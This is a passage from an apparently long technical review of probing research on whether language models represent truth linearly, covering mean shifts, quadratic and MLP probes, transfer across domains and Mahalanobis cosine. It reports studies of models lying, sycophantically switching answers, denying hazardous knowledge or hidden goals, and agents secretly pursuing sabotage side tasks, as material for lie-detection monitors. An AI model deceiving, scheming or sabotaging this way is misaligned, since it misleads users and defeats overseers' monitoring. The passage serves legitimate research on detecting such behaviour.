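| Nearer convex hull (the region spanned by a class's examples) | Can curve | 0.810 |

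The rule that picks the nearer class average uses distances, but its boundary is flat because the points equally far from two averages form a hyperplane. None of the three rules that allow a curved boundary beats logistic regression by more than 0.002 on any model. Cho and colleagues describe all the rules as falling within 0.02 of the linear probe, but some do worse than it by up to 0.05.

On Qwen2-7B, they also fitted the quadratic boundary from the calculation above, with a separate covariance for each class. It scored 0.921, compared with 0.910 for logistic regression. Scores varied by about 0.04 between splits of the data, so this is at most weak evidence that differences between the covariances help separate true from false. Giving each class two or three centres instead of one lowered the score, which suggests that each class forms a single cluster.

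These comparisons could have missed some nonlinear structure, because partial least squares tends to keep directions in which the class averages differ. If true and false answers differed only in their spread along some direction, like the two concentric rings, the method would tend to discard that direction before any curved rule could use it.

Tests without this preselection are therefore more informative. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares how well linear probes and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a model. MLPs are small neural networks that can draw curved boundaries. Across three models and four benchmarks, the two kinds of probe differed by at most 0.010 in AUROC, and by at most 0.005 in ten of the twelve combinations. On one benchmark, every probe scored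 at least 0.997, which left almost no room for improvement. TruthfulQA is a better test because scores there ranged from 0.904 to 0.925, leaving more room for a curved boundary to help, but the MLP's largest advantage was 0.010.

### How much of the signal is a mean shift?

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, separated the signal into its components. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, along with TruthfulQA and two collections of dialogues with faithful and hallucinated replies. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

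| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression after removing the mean shift | 0.499 |
| Penalised logistic regression after whitening | 0.790 |
| Mean shift alone | 0.834 |
| Mean shift and four further directions | 0.891 |
| Shrinkage discriminant analysis | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Penalised logistic regression | 0.952 |
| MLP with 256 hidden units | 0.952 |

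The mean shift alone does fairly well, but it ignores how activations vary within each class. Correcting for that variation requires estimating the covariance matrix Σ, which has about 8 million distinct entries for activations of this size. The datasets contain between 4,135 and 20,000 examples. Shrinkage discriminant analysis stabilises the estimate by blending it with a matrix that has equal variance in every direction. This closes 73% of the gap between the mean shift alone and penalised logistic regression.

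Lee and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap of 0.032 may come from departures from normal distributions or from the effect of the penalty. Statistical tests did reject normality for both classes in all nine combinations. But shrinkage discriminant analysis and logistic regression both draw flat boundaries, so a gap between them can't be evidence for a curved boundary.

The fall to 0.499 after removing the mean shift is weak evidence about curvature, although it looks like the strongest result in the table. Removing the component along μ₁ − μ₀ makes the two training averages identical. Every linear score then has the same average for both classes, so logistic regression does best by setting all its weights to zero. Its AUROC would fall to about 0.5 on any dataset, including one with a strongly curved boundary. If we lifted the inner of the two rings slightly off the page, the mean shift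 would be vertical. Removing the vertical coordinate would put a linear probe back at 0.5, although a circle would still separate the rings perfectly. The same caution applies to Cho and colleagues' erasure experiments, which brought detection down to between 0.48 and 0.51.

The MLP comparison is better evidence. The MLP had access to the whole activation and could have used differences in spread between the classes, yet it stayed within 0.002 of penalised logistic regression in all nine combinations. Lee and colleagues also compared how far each class spreads along its main directions on TruthfulQA, and found correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between the classes. This only partly supports equal covariances, because it compares the amounts of spread and not the directions. For example, a wide ellipse and a tall one can have the same two diameters, but the best boundary between them is curved.

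The size of the penalty matters more than the choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe. On the instruction-tuned versions of the three models, logistic regression scored 0.935 with a weak penalty and 0.957 with a penalty a thousand times stronger, while an MLP scored 0.950. A nonlinear probe's advantage is therefore convincing evidence of nonlinear structure only if the linear probe is well tuned.

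Whitening is relevant to the claim about distance because it rescales the activations to vary equally in every direction, which makes straight-line distance the same as Mahalanobis distance. The penalty prevents a linear probe from freely undoing this rescaling, and whitening amplifies low-variance directions that carry mostly noise. The drop from 0.952 to 0.790 shows that the choice of distance measure can strongly affect a linear detector, and that a measure estimated from limited data can make it much worse.

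### What can paired answers show?

Cho et al. and Lee et al. supplied the text and recorded the activations as the model processed it (teacher forcing), rather than using answers the models had generated. Both used paired data, in which the same question or dialogue appears with a correct and an incorrect continuation.

In this design, both classes contain the same questions, so a question's topic and difficulty can't predict the label. The labels are also fixed in advance, whereas someone has to judge whether a freely written answer is correct. Both teams checked whether the probes might be using the length of the answer, and found that length alone gave AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61.

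But pairing also makes a flat boundary more likely to suffice. We can think of an activation as the sum of a part that depends on the question and a part that depends on the answer. Since both classes contain the same questions, the question part adds the same covariance to each. If questions account for most of the variation, the two classes will have nearly equal covariances, and a flat boundary is optimal for normally distributed clusters with equal covariances. When a model writes its own answers, it makes more mistakes on some questions than on others, so correct and incorrect answers come from different mixtures of questions and their covariances may differ more.

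A direction learned from supplied answers may also fail on answers the model writes itself. Lee and colleagues tested this on 817 answers to TruthfulQA by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 447 of them factual. The mean shift from paired data had an AUROC of 0.477 on these answers, although a probe reached 0.943 on the paired data itself. The mean shift computed from the model's own answers was nearly perpendicular to the paired one, with a cosine of −0.095. The paired direction failed to transfer, but a different flat boundary might have separated the model's own answers well.

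Paired data can therefore show that activations contain linearly readable information about whether a given answer is correct, but not that the same boundary works when the model generates its own text, or that the information distinguishes lies from mistakes.

### A quadratic probe on real lies

*Beyond Liars' Bench* covers lies that the models themselves told. The main experiment used Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The probes were trained on 1,000 examples, in which the lies were outright fabrications, and tested on four datasets from Liars' Bench. In these datasets, a model argues for something false about itself, conceals that it knows the user's gender, gives wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions, or denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions.

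One probe is quadratic, with the score wᵀh + hᵀWh + b and restrictions on the matrix W to limit the number of parameters. The best boundary between normal clusters with unequal covariances has the same form, so this probe directly tests for that kind of structure. Averaged over the four datasets and two layers, the quadratic probe had an AUROC of 0.42 and logistic regression had 0.47, both below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

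The averages hide large differences between datasets. When models argued for something false about themselves, logistic regression scored 0.76 at the earlier layer and 0.84 at the later one, while the quadratic probe stayed below 0.70. When models denied hazardous knowledge, both kinds of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.16. Both had found a direction related to these lies but with true and false reversed, which a curved boundary does not correct.

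For a second model, Gemma-2-27B, the training examples also included omissions and exaggerations. This time the quadratic probe scored higher, averaging 0.54 against 0.49 for logistic regression across ordinary activations and a sparse re-encoding of them. The advantage comes mostly from the denials of hazardous knowledge, where the quadratic probe scored 0.54 on ordinary activations and logistic regression scored 0.35. On these denials, logistic regression did worse than guessing, and the quadratic probe did only slightly better than guessing.

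For comparison, *Beyond Liars' Bench* gives an upper bound of 0.93 on Mistral-Small, using a logistic probe trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half. This probe also used different tokens. The researchers appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No" after each reply, then applied the probe to the activations there. The difference between 0.47 and 0.93 therefore combines the effects of changing the training data and the tokens.

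A logistic probe that read the follow-up question but learned from the original 1,000 examples averaged only 0.41, so at those tokens almost all of the difference in score came from matching the training data to the test. The probe behind the upper bound is linear, so a flat boundary can separate lies from honest replies quite well within each dataset. Some of this separation may come from shortcuts, such as the one Al Zami and colleagues found in denials of hazardous knowledge.

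### Where nonlinear probes have done better

The clearest counterexamples come from more varied data. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) scores every token of a freely written text by the probability that it belongs to a hallucination. It replaces a linear probe with an MLP that compresses the activation over several layers. Lee and colleagues cite the result as a case where MLPs beat linear probes. They attribute the difference from their own results to the task, since their probes judge a whole answer once.

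That explanation is plausible. A token-level probe must handle names, dates, punctuation and ordinary words, whose activations differ for reasons unrelated to truth. Each type of token might need its own threshold, which an MLP can learn but a single hyperplane may not provide. The choice of layer may also matter. Liang and Wang place their probe at 95% of the model's depth, whereas Cho and colleagues found the best layers of models with at least a billion parameters between 46% and 75%.

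Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compare linear and nonlinear probes in more detail in *Telling FIBS*. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model's final response contains something it believes to be false. For each of six layers, they trained a linear probe and an MLP with 256 hidden units, both using activations from a single token. For tests on new tasks, they averaged the probes' scores across the six layers. The held-out figures in the table are instead averages of the six probes' separate AUROCs.

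| Test | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out transcripts, Qwen3.5-397B | 0.925 | 0.956 |
| Held-out transcripts, Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.969 | 0.982 |
| Held-out transcripts, Kimi K3 | 0.923 | 0.917 |
| Sabotage by an agent, Kimi K3 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Denials of a hidden goal, median of eight models | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The MLP is ahead by 0.031 and 0.013 on held-out transcripts from two of the models. Both gains are larger than any Lee and colleagues found over a well-tuned linear probe on paired answers. On Kimi K3 the MLP is slightly behind, but only because Hollinsworth and colleagues reused training settings they had chosen for the Qwen model. With settings chosen for Kimi K3, the MLP reached 0.946.

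The held-out figures may understate how well both kinds of probe can do, because they come from a single pass over the training data and both probes did best at the highest learning rate tried. The linear probe's loss was still falling steeply at that rate, from 0.442 to 0.339 over the last step. Better training might shrink the MLP's advantage, much as a stronger penalty reversed it in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

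The advantage may also come from how the data was constructed. About three quarters of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply. "Yes" is honest after an accurate answer and a lie after a deceptive one, while "No" is the reverse. Suppose one coordinate is +1 if the earlier answer was honest and −1 if it was deceptive, and another is +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No".

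| Earlier answer | Reply | Coordinates | Product | Is the reply a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | (1, 1) | 1 | No |
| Honest | No | (1, −1) | −1 | Yes |
| Deceptive | Yes | (−1, 1) | −1 | Yes |
| Deceptive | No | (−1, −1) | 1 | No |

The lies are at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the honest replies. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already computed whether the reply fits the earlier answer and represents the result along a direction. An MLP can multiply the two coordinates itself, so it might detect lies by combining two linear features, even if the model has no curved representation of truth. The linear probes' high scores suggest that the models already do much of this computation, but the MLP may be doing the rest.

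The MLP's advantage is also less consistent on new tasks. In the sabotage test, agents secretly pursued a side task while working on a legitimate one, and the probes had to identify the steps from the start of the side task onwards. The MLP was clearly ahead on Kimi K3, but on Nemotron-3 Ultra the linear probe caught more of these steps than any other detector at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Another test used models trained to pursue hidden goals and deny having them. The MLP's median score was slightly lower than the linear probe's, and on a model that secretly assumes its user is a woman, the MLP scored 0.80 and the linear probe 0.90.

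Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained larger gains with two other probe designs, which combine activations from many tokens and all six layers. Both reached at least 0.997 on held-out transcripts for the Qwen model and 0.98 on sabotage by Kimi K3. These probes are also nonlinear, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the benefit of more input from that of a more flexible boundary. But the single-token MLP, which is nonlinear too, gained much less. The activation at one token may lack some of the evidence, in which case no boundary, flat or curved, could recover it.

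### Cones of truth directions

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, approached the question through interventions. They gave models simple statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and asked for "Yes" if the statement was true and "No" if it was false. They then searched for several directions at right angles to one another, each of which had to meet three conditions:

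- Adding the direction to the activations of a false statement makes the model answer "Yes".
- Removing the direction from the activations of a true statement makes it answer "No".
- The intervention barely changes the model's responses to unrelated instructions.

A cone consists of all the directions made by adding several directions together with non-negative weights. Yu and colleagues drew 64 random directions from each cone and measured how often removing one of them turned a truthful answer into an untruthful one. For five-dimensional cones, this happened for 100% of answers in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and 97.3% in Gemma-2-9B. The rate was lower in the smallest models, at 65.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and 27.1% in Gemma-2-2B.

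In Gemma-2-9B, the first direction of each cone had a cosine of between 0.12 and 0.23 with the ordinary mean shift, and the others had cosines of around a billionth. Yu and colleagues conclude that the mean shift captures only one part of a richer structure. The angles are weak evidence for this. Random directions in about 4,000 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.013, far larger than a billionth, so the search procedure probably forced these directions to be at right angles to the mean shift. More interestingly, interventions along such directions still change the model's answers.

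It is less certain that these directions represent truth. Because the correct answer to a true statement is always "Yes", a direction that makes the model more likely to agree would also meet the first two conditions. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with "true" and "false" made no significant difference, but this change does not distinguish truth from agreement. Asking models to answer "No" to true statements would be a better test.

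Finding several causal directions is evidence against truth occupying a single dimension, but a flat boundary could still separate true from false. Even if all the directions represent truth, a linear probe can combine them by giving each a weight. Yu and colleagues agree that their results do not necessarily show a nonlinear representation, and suggest that the directions may correspond to related properties such as certainty or the subject of a statement.

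## Does one direction serve every kind of truth?

Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that short factual statements share a truth direction. Solving a maths problem correctly, judging an action wrong and giving in to a mistaken user have much less in common than these statements do. If one direction covered them all, researchers could fit a lie detector to simple facts and use it on the other tasks. Most attempts to do this have failed, either because the model has no shared direction or because the training data were too narrow to reveal it.

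### Seven tasks, seven probes

In 2025, a group of researchers fitted linear probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. They used seven question-answering datasets:

- TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which test general knowledge
- BioASQ, which tests biomedical knowledge
- SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set
- GSM8K and SVAMP, which contain maths word problems

The models included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For that model, the probes read activations at the end of the answer, from layer 21 of 28 and from the last layer.

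Probes fitted to different tasks had nearly orthogonal weight vectors and mostly transferred poorly, except among the three general-knowledge datasets. The researchers also fitted sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The general-knowledge probes shared more than 30% of their nonzero weights, while most other pairs shared less than 15%.

More varied training data did not solve the problem. A linear probe trained on six tasks did worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh directly. The researchers then tried a mixture of 16 small neural networks, with a layer that selected which networks to use for each activation. It did no better than the linear probe trained on the same six tasks, so a more flexible boundary did not help. The researchers suggest that each task's activations form a separate cluster. If so, knowing where the boundary lies in six clusters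 would be little help in locating it in the seventh.

Poor transfer also makes it hard to set a threshold. The researchers wanted a probe that would accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. They compared the default threshold with conformal prediction, which sets the threshold using labelled examples and guarantees the target error rate if new data resemble those examples.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, average |
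|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Only the last method stayed below 30% with any consistency, and it did so by rejecting three quarters of the correct answers.

The transfer scores are much better evidence against a universal direction than the comparison of weights is. If two entries of an activation carry the same information, a sparse probe may keep either one, so two probes that detect the same property can use entirely different entries. The labels also limit what the experiment can show about lying. They record whether an answer was correct, and a model that miscalculates may well represent its wrong answer as true.

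### Nearly orthogonal directions that transfer

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared directions for multiple-choice questions in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the correct one. They averaged these differences to get a direction for each of three benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science), the high-school biology questions in MMLU (a large collection of exam questions) and TruthfulQA. The cosine between any two of a model's three directions was at most about 0.31, and in Llama-3.1-8B it was at most 0.10.

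Their transfer results show that these cosines poorly predict whether a direction for one subject will work on another. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16. Yet choosing answers with the science direction gave an accuracy on biology 20.4 percentage points higher than choosing the answer with the highest average token probability. The biology direction brought no improvement on biology. The science direction also raised accuracy on world history by 13.5 points, although the two subjects share hardly any content.

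Noise is a likely reason for the low cosines. MMLU has only 10 to 30 calibration questions per subject, too few to precisely estimate a direction with thousands of entries. If two estimates of the same direction each have a cosine of 0.5 with it, and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other will be only about 0.25.

The science direction helped much less on TruthfulQA. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, it improved accuracy by 4.8 points, while TruthfulQA's own direction improved it by 41.5. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent factual correctness and the kind of truthfulness that TruthfulQA tests along separate directions. But the wrong answers in TruthfulQA are popular misconceptions, so the same result could also occur if the science direction partly tracks how familiar an answer sounds.

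### Harder tasks and unusual wording

Probes may sometimes fail to transfer because they read a layer where the model hasn't yet computed whether the statement is true. Poulis and colleagues tested this with statements that take different numbers of steps to check. The simplest statements name a city and its country. Harder ones state how many cities on a list are in a given country, or give the result of a calculation with up to three operations.

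In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for simple facts were almost perfect from the early to middle layers, while probes for arithmetic became accurate much later. Probes for counting over five or six cities followed the arithmetic pattern, but those for counting over two cities followed the factual one, probably because the model can check "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" by looking up each city separately. Comparing tasks at any single layer may therefore test one task before the model has finished processing it.

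Transfer worsened considerably when statements required a few more steps. The truth directions also changed when Poulis and colleagues told the model to assess whether each statement was correct, and transfer to statements about simple facts could then improve.

Superficial changes in wording can also make truth harder to detect. Another team tested this in 2025 with four model families and five datasets. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into other languages, and reordered words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They then measured how well three methods separated true statements from false ones: a linear probe, a nonlinear probe, and asking the model how likely the statement was to be true.

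All three methods got worse as the statements became less like ordinary text, as measured by the probability the model assigned to them. Translating the statements hurt performance especially badly, even though it did not make them measurably less probable. Performance declined about as steeply on exam questions the model answered correctly as on the full set, so a correct answer in the usual format is not evidence that the model's representation of the fact is robust.

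The third method uses no probe, so its decline suggests that the model itself distinguishes true from false statements less reliably when the wording is unusual, and that a better probe boundary would solve only part of the problem. Negation was an exception and barely affected the nonlinear probe. The team concluded that the earlier failures on negated statements came from the particular probes and not from the model's representations, which agrees with Bürger and colleagues' account.

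### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

According to the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, some truth directions work for almost every kind of truth, some for a few kinds, and some for only one. The researchers who proposed it in 2026 built a set of true and false claims covering five kinds of truth.

| Kind of truth | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Triangles have three sides | Triangles have four sides |
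| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on whether a described action is wrong | The opposite verdict |

Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote the first four kinds, and the researchers checked them by hand. The ethical examples came from an existing collection of moral judgements. The false claims mix negations, changed quantities and substituted facts, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting the word "not".

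The researchers also built a set of sycophantic lies. They asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions to establish which answers it believed, then asked again with a message from a user who claimed to be an expert and favoured a particular answer. In 8.5% of cases, the model switched to the user's answer, which the researchers counted as a lie. They paired each lie with an honest reply to the same question, given when the same supposed expert favoured the answer the model already believed. The model agrees with the user in both replies, so agreement alone does not distinguish the lie from the honest reply.

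A second set contains expectation-inverted lies, where the context makes a false statement the expected reply. A reply's literal truth then no longer matches its honesty in context. The researchers used this set to find out which of the two a probe detects.

Probes transferred well between most of the five kinds of truth. A probe fitted to definitional truths had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. But AUROC fell to about 0.55 on expectation-inverted lies, as it did on the sycophantic lies described earlier. Transfer in the opposite direction was also poor. A probe fitted to sycophantic lies reached 0.60 on definitional truths, and some scores were as low as about 0.28, which means the probe usually ranked false statements above true ones.

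Joint training recovered good performance on every domain, including both sets of lies, so a single direction can work for all of these data.

### Orthogonal probes that give the same verdicts

The researchers then tested whether the angle between two probes predicts how well one transfers to the other's data. The ordinary cosine predicted transfer poorly, because it was close to zero for most pairs, including definitional and empirical truths, where transfer was almost perfect.

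In an invented example with two-dimensional activations, one probe has weights (1, 1) and the other has (1, −1). Their dot product is zero, so they look unrelated by ordinary cosine similarity.

| Statement | Activation | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (10, 1) | 11 | 9 |
| True | (10, −1) | 9 | 11 |
| False | (−10, 1) | −9 | −11 |
| False | (−10, −1) | −11 | −9 |

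Both probes separate true from false perfectly. They differ only in how they weight the second coordinate, which hardly varies and so barely affects the scores. The ordinary cosine gives this difference as much importance as the probes' similarity in the first coordinate.

Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting each direction by how much the data vary along it. For weight vectors u and v and data with covariance matrix Σ, it is

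MCS(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv)).

In the example, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1. The similarity is therefore (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98. This similarity is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the data, which explains why it is so closely related to transfer.

The ordinary cosine can also make probes look more alike than they are. Probes with weights (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98, but on these four activations their Mahalanobis cosine is 0 and their AUROCs are 0.875 and 0.125.

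The name comes from Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the variance when comparing two activations. Rescaling the activations requires the inverse rescaling of a probe's weights to keep its scores the same, so comparing weights requires Σ where comparing activations requires its inverse.

The researchers used this weighted cosine to compare each probe with one fitted to the test data. It predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The activations had 8,192 entries but varied mainly along fewer than 200 directions, so two probes' weights could differ along thousands of other directions with little effect on their scores.

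The researchers probably made this worse by training their probes with logistic regression and a very weak penalty. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), which studies transfer between models, finds that weakly penalised logistic probes amplify directions with low variance. Transfer consistently improved as the probes corrected less for covariance and so moved closer to the plain mean shift. On TruthfulQA, the last step towards the mean shift lowered AUROC on the original model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised it on other models from 0.81 to 0.82. The probe that works best on one dataset or model therefore does not always transfer best.

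### Why does the Mahalanobis cosine predict transfer?

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) repeats the comparison with other models, layers and tasks, and explains why the relationship is so close to a straight line.

| Model and task | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truth | 0.980 | 0.441 |
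| Llama-3.1-8B, truth | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truth | 0.994 | 0.656 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender classification | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |

Their explanation starts with a probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the new data, s. This is the gap between its average scores for true and false examples, divided by the typical spread of scores within each class. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, then

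AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The reference probe is the best linear probe for the new data, with weights Σₚ⁻¹δ. Here δ is the mean shift and Σₚ is the average covariance within the two classes. When the classes are equally common, the total covariance is Σₚ + ¼δδᵀ. If we substitute this into the formula for the Mahalanobis cosine and assume that the reference probe separates the classes very well, the result simplifies to

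MCS = s/√(4 + s²).

Both quantities now depend only on s. Both rise steeply around zero and then level off at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line.

| s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight-line approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

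The approximation in the last column is 0.5 + MCS/√π. The relationship weakens when one class is much more common than the other or when the reference probe is far from optimal. With mean-shift probes, R² fell to 0.79.

Researchers still need labels to predict transfer with this result. To calculate the similarity, they have to fit the reference probe on labelled examples from the new domain, and they could use those examples to measure the old probe's AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues suggest that future work might fit the reference probe without labels, for example with contrast-consistent search.

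Nearly orthogonal weight vectors therefore don't support the case against a universal direction, because they aren't evidence of separate representations of truth. In the seven-task experiment, the ordinary cosine correlated only moderately with transfer (r = 0.59), as we would expect if much of the angle came from directions that barely affect the scores. The poor transfer still needs explaining, however. If the relationship between Mahalanobis cosine and transfer holds for those tasks too, the Mahalanobis cosines between their probes would also be low.

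The success of the Mahalanobis cosine also counts against the claim that Euclidean geometry in activation space is meaningful, at least for angles between probes. But explaining that success doesn't require curvature. The covariance matrix is the same everywhere for a given dataset, so a single linear rescaling of the activations turns the Mahalanobis cosine into an ordinary one.

### Shared directions or sums of separate ones?

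To isolate directions of different generality, the researchers behind the spectrum hypothesis used repeated projection:

1. They fitted a linear classifier to examples from all domains together and recorded its weight vector w.
2. They removed that direction from every activation h by replacing h with h − (w·h / w·w)w. The new activations all score zero along w.
3. They fitted another classifier to what remained and repeated the procedure until they had five general directions.
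4. They did the same for groups of domains, to find and remove directions that only some domains share.
5. They fitted classifiers to one domain at a time, recording four specific directions for each.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on an insider-trading scenario. Most of the specific directions worked well on their own domain but were close to chance on the others.

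In a separate test, the researchers erased all the linear information about one kind of truth and fitted new probes to the other kinds. These probes were still perfect on their own domains, but they now transferred to some domains and failed on others. The failures depended on which kind of truth the researchers had erased. In a model fitted to these results, most of the shared structure was in directions used by three to six domains, and much less was in directions used by all domains or only one.

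These experiments do not show that the model uses a general truth direction. Suppose it stores truth about cities along the first coordinate, with true statements at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). It stores truth about arithmetic along the second, with true statements at (0, 1) and false ones at (0, −1). Probes fitted to each topic separately are orthogonal, and neither works on the other topic. A probe trained on both topics has weights (1, 1) and classifies every statement correctly. Repeated projection would yield (1, 1) as a general direction, although the model stores neither kind of truth along it.

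To distinguish a shared direction from such a sum, researchers can test the jointly trained probe on a kind of truth missing from its training data. If a third topic used a third coordinate, the weights (1, 1, 0) would do no better than guessing on it. The seven-task experiment included this kind of test, and transfer to the missing task was poor. The spectrum researchers trained their joint probe on examples from every domain. The two results are compatible because one direction can cover many known kinds of truth and still fail on a new one.

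Poulis and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on more than 40 varied datasets improved transfer to other tasks. A large enough collection may reveal a shared direction, or it may simply be more likely to include something similar to any new task. The spectrum researchers recommend training lie detectors on the most varied data available, but warn that new types of deception may still go undetected.

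### Steering with general and specific directions

If the model uses a general truth direction, steering along it should affect how truthfully the model answers. The spectrum researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. They then added a multiple of one direction to the model's internal state at layer 15 and measured the difference again.

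Specific directions increased the difference by 0.05 on average, multiplying the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 1.05. The general direction reduced it by 0.07, multiplying the odds by about 0.93, because it raised the probability of the wrong answer by a larger factor than that of the correct one. The effects were larger on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one.

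The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones and that only the specific ones influence the model's output. If so, a general direction could help detect lies but not prevent them. The evidence is limited, because the effects are small and the test contains only factual questions, which resemble the data behind many of the specific directions. The general direction also reflects sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy reduced the difference even more. A test that included sycophantic lies might have favoured the general direction.

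### How post-training affects sycophancy

How similarly a model represents different kinds of truth also depends on its training. The spectrum researchers compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with chat versions of the same models, which have also had post-training to follow instructions and hold conversations. In the base models, probes for sycophantic lies were more similar to probes for other kinds of truth than in the chat models, and they transferred better. Post-training had apparently made the representation of sycophancy less like the others. The researchers suggest that this might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models.

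The effect appeared in Llama models with the weak penalty used elsewhere in the study. In two Qwen models, it appeared only with a penalty 10,000 times stronger, so its size depends partly on how the researchers fitted the probes. The comparison also can't show that the change in representation causes the sycophancy, since post-training could produce both independently.

The spectrum experiments looked only for linear structure. A chat model could still represent sycophantic lies and false statements in a shared nonlinear form that these probes would miss. The mixture of neural networks in the seven-task experiment found no such form, but it was trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, and none of the seven involved lying to please a user.

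## Does the truth direction change with context?

A lie detector has to work during long conversations, after the model has read documents, played characters or received instructions to deceive. Suppose a probe scores a statement as true on its own but as false at the end of such a conversation. The model may now represent the statement as false, or it may still represent it as true but along a different direction. It's also possible that the probe never measured truth, only something that correlated with truth in its training data. We can't tell which explanation is right from the reversed score alone, and the reversal isn't evidence that the model's representation of truth is curved.

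### Adding a passage to the prompt

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how truth-related activations change when a model reads a passage first. They gave each model a claim in four prompts, which told it to support or refute the claim, with or without a passage. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. Subtracting the activation before a false response from the one before a true response gives a truth vector for that claim: v without the passage and v′ with it. The angle between them is

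θ = arccos(v·v′ / (|v||v′|)).

They averaged this angle over all the claims in a dataset and compared the vectors' lengths. The four models had 3 to 12 billion parameters, and the passages included fact-checks, film synopses and summaries of bills.

In every model, the two vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers. The angle between them then fell sharply, reaching its minimum near layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller ones. After that it stayed level or rose, depending on the dataset, but it never reached zero. The near-right angles in early layers may mean little, because probes usually classified claims poorly there.

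Passages that contradicted a model's stored knowledge shifted the vectors more than passages that agreed with it. In three of the four models, the angle for contradicting passages kept rising in later layers. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradicting passages produced angles 13 to 22 degrees larger than random text did, while agreeing passages produced angles from 10 degrees smaller to 2 degrees larger. However, the passages came from a dataset designed for larger models, so these four may not have stored the same knowledge.

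Passages also tended to lengthen the truth vectors, though not in every model. In the larger models, relevant passages differed from random text mainly in their effect on the vectors' angle, and in the smaller models mainly in their effect on length.

These angles could be large even if a shared truth direction doesn't rotate. Each is the angle between two noisy vectors for a single claim, and noise alone can make such an angle large, as it probably did in Armstrong and colleagues' comparison of subjects. The averages over many claims, with and without a passage, could still point the same way.

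The angle also doesn't depend on which response is true, because swapping the labels for a claim reverses both of its truth vectors and leaves the angle between them unchanged. The angle measures how a passage changes the difference between preparing to support a claim and preparing to refute it. Both truth and the choice of answer may contribute to that difference.

Adarsh and colleagues also ran tests that do depend on the labels. Linear probes classified the responses more accurately than a small neural network did, so they found no sign of a curved boundary. When the prompt included a passage, steering along the mean shift switched the answer in every test case in three models. In Qwen3-4B, it did so in 11% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. They did not test whether a probe fitted on prompts without passages still works on prompts with them. Bao and colleagues had found that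 probes fitted to single statements transferred to questions about a passage, so probes may transfer well despite a sizeable angle.

### Facts that flip during a conversation

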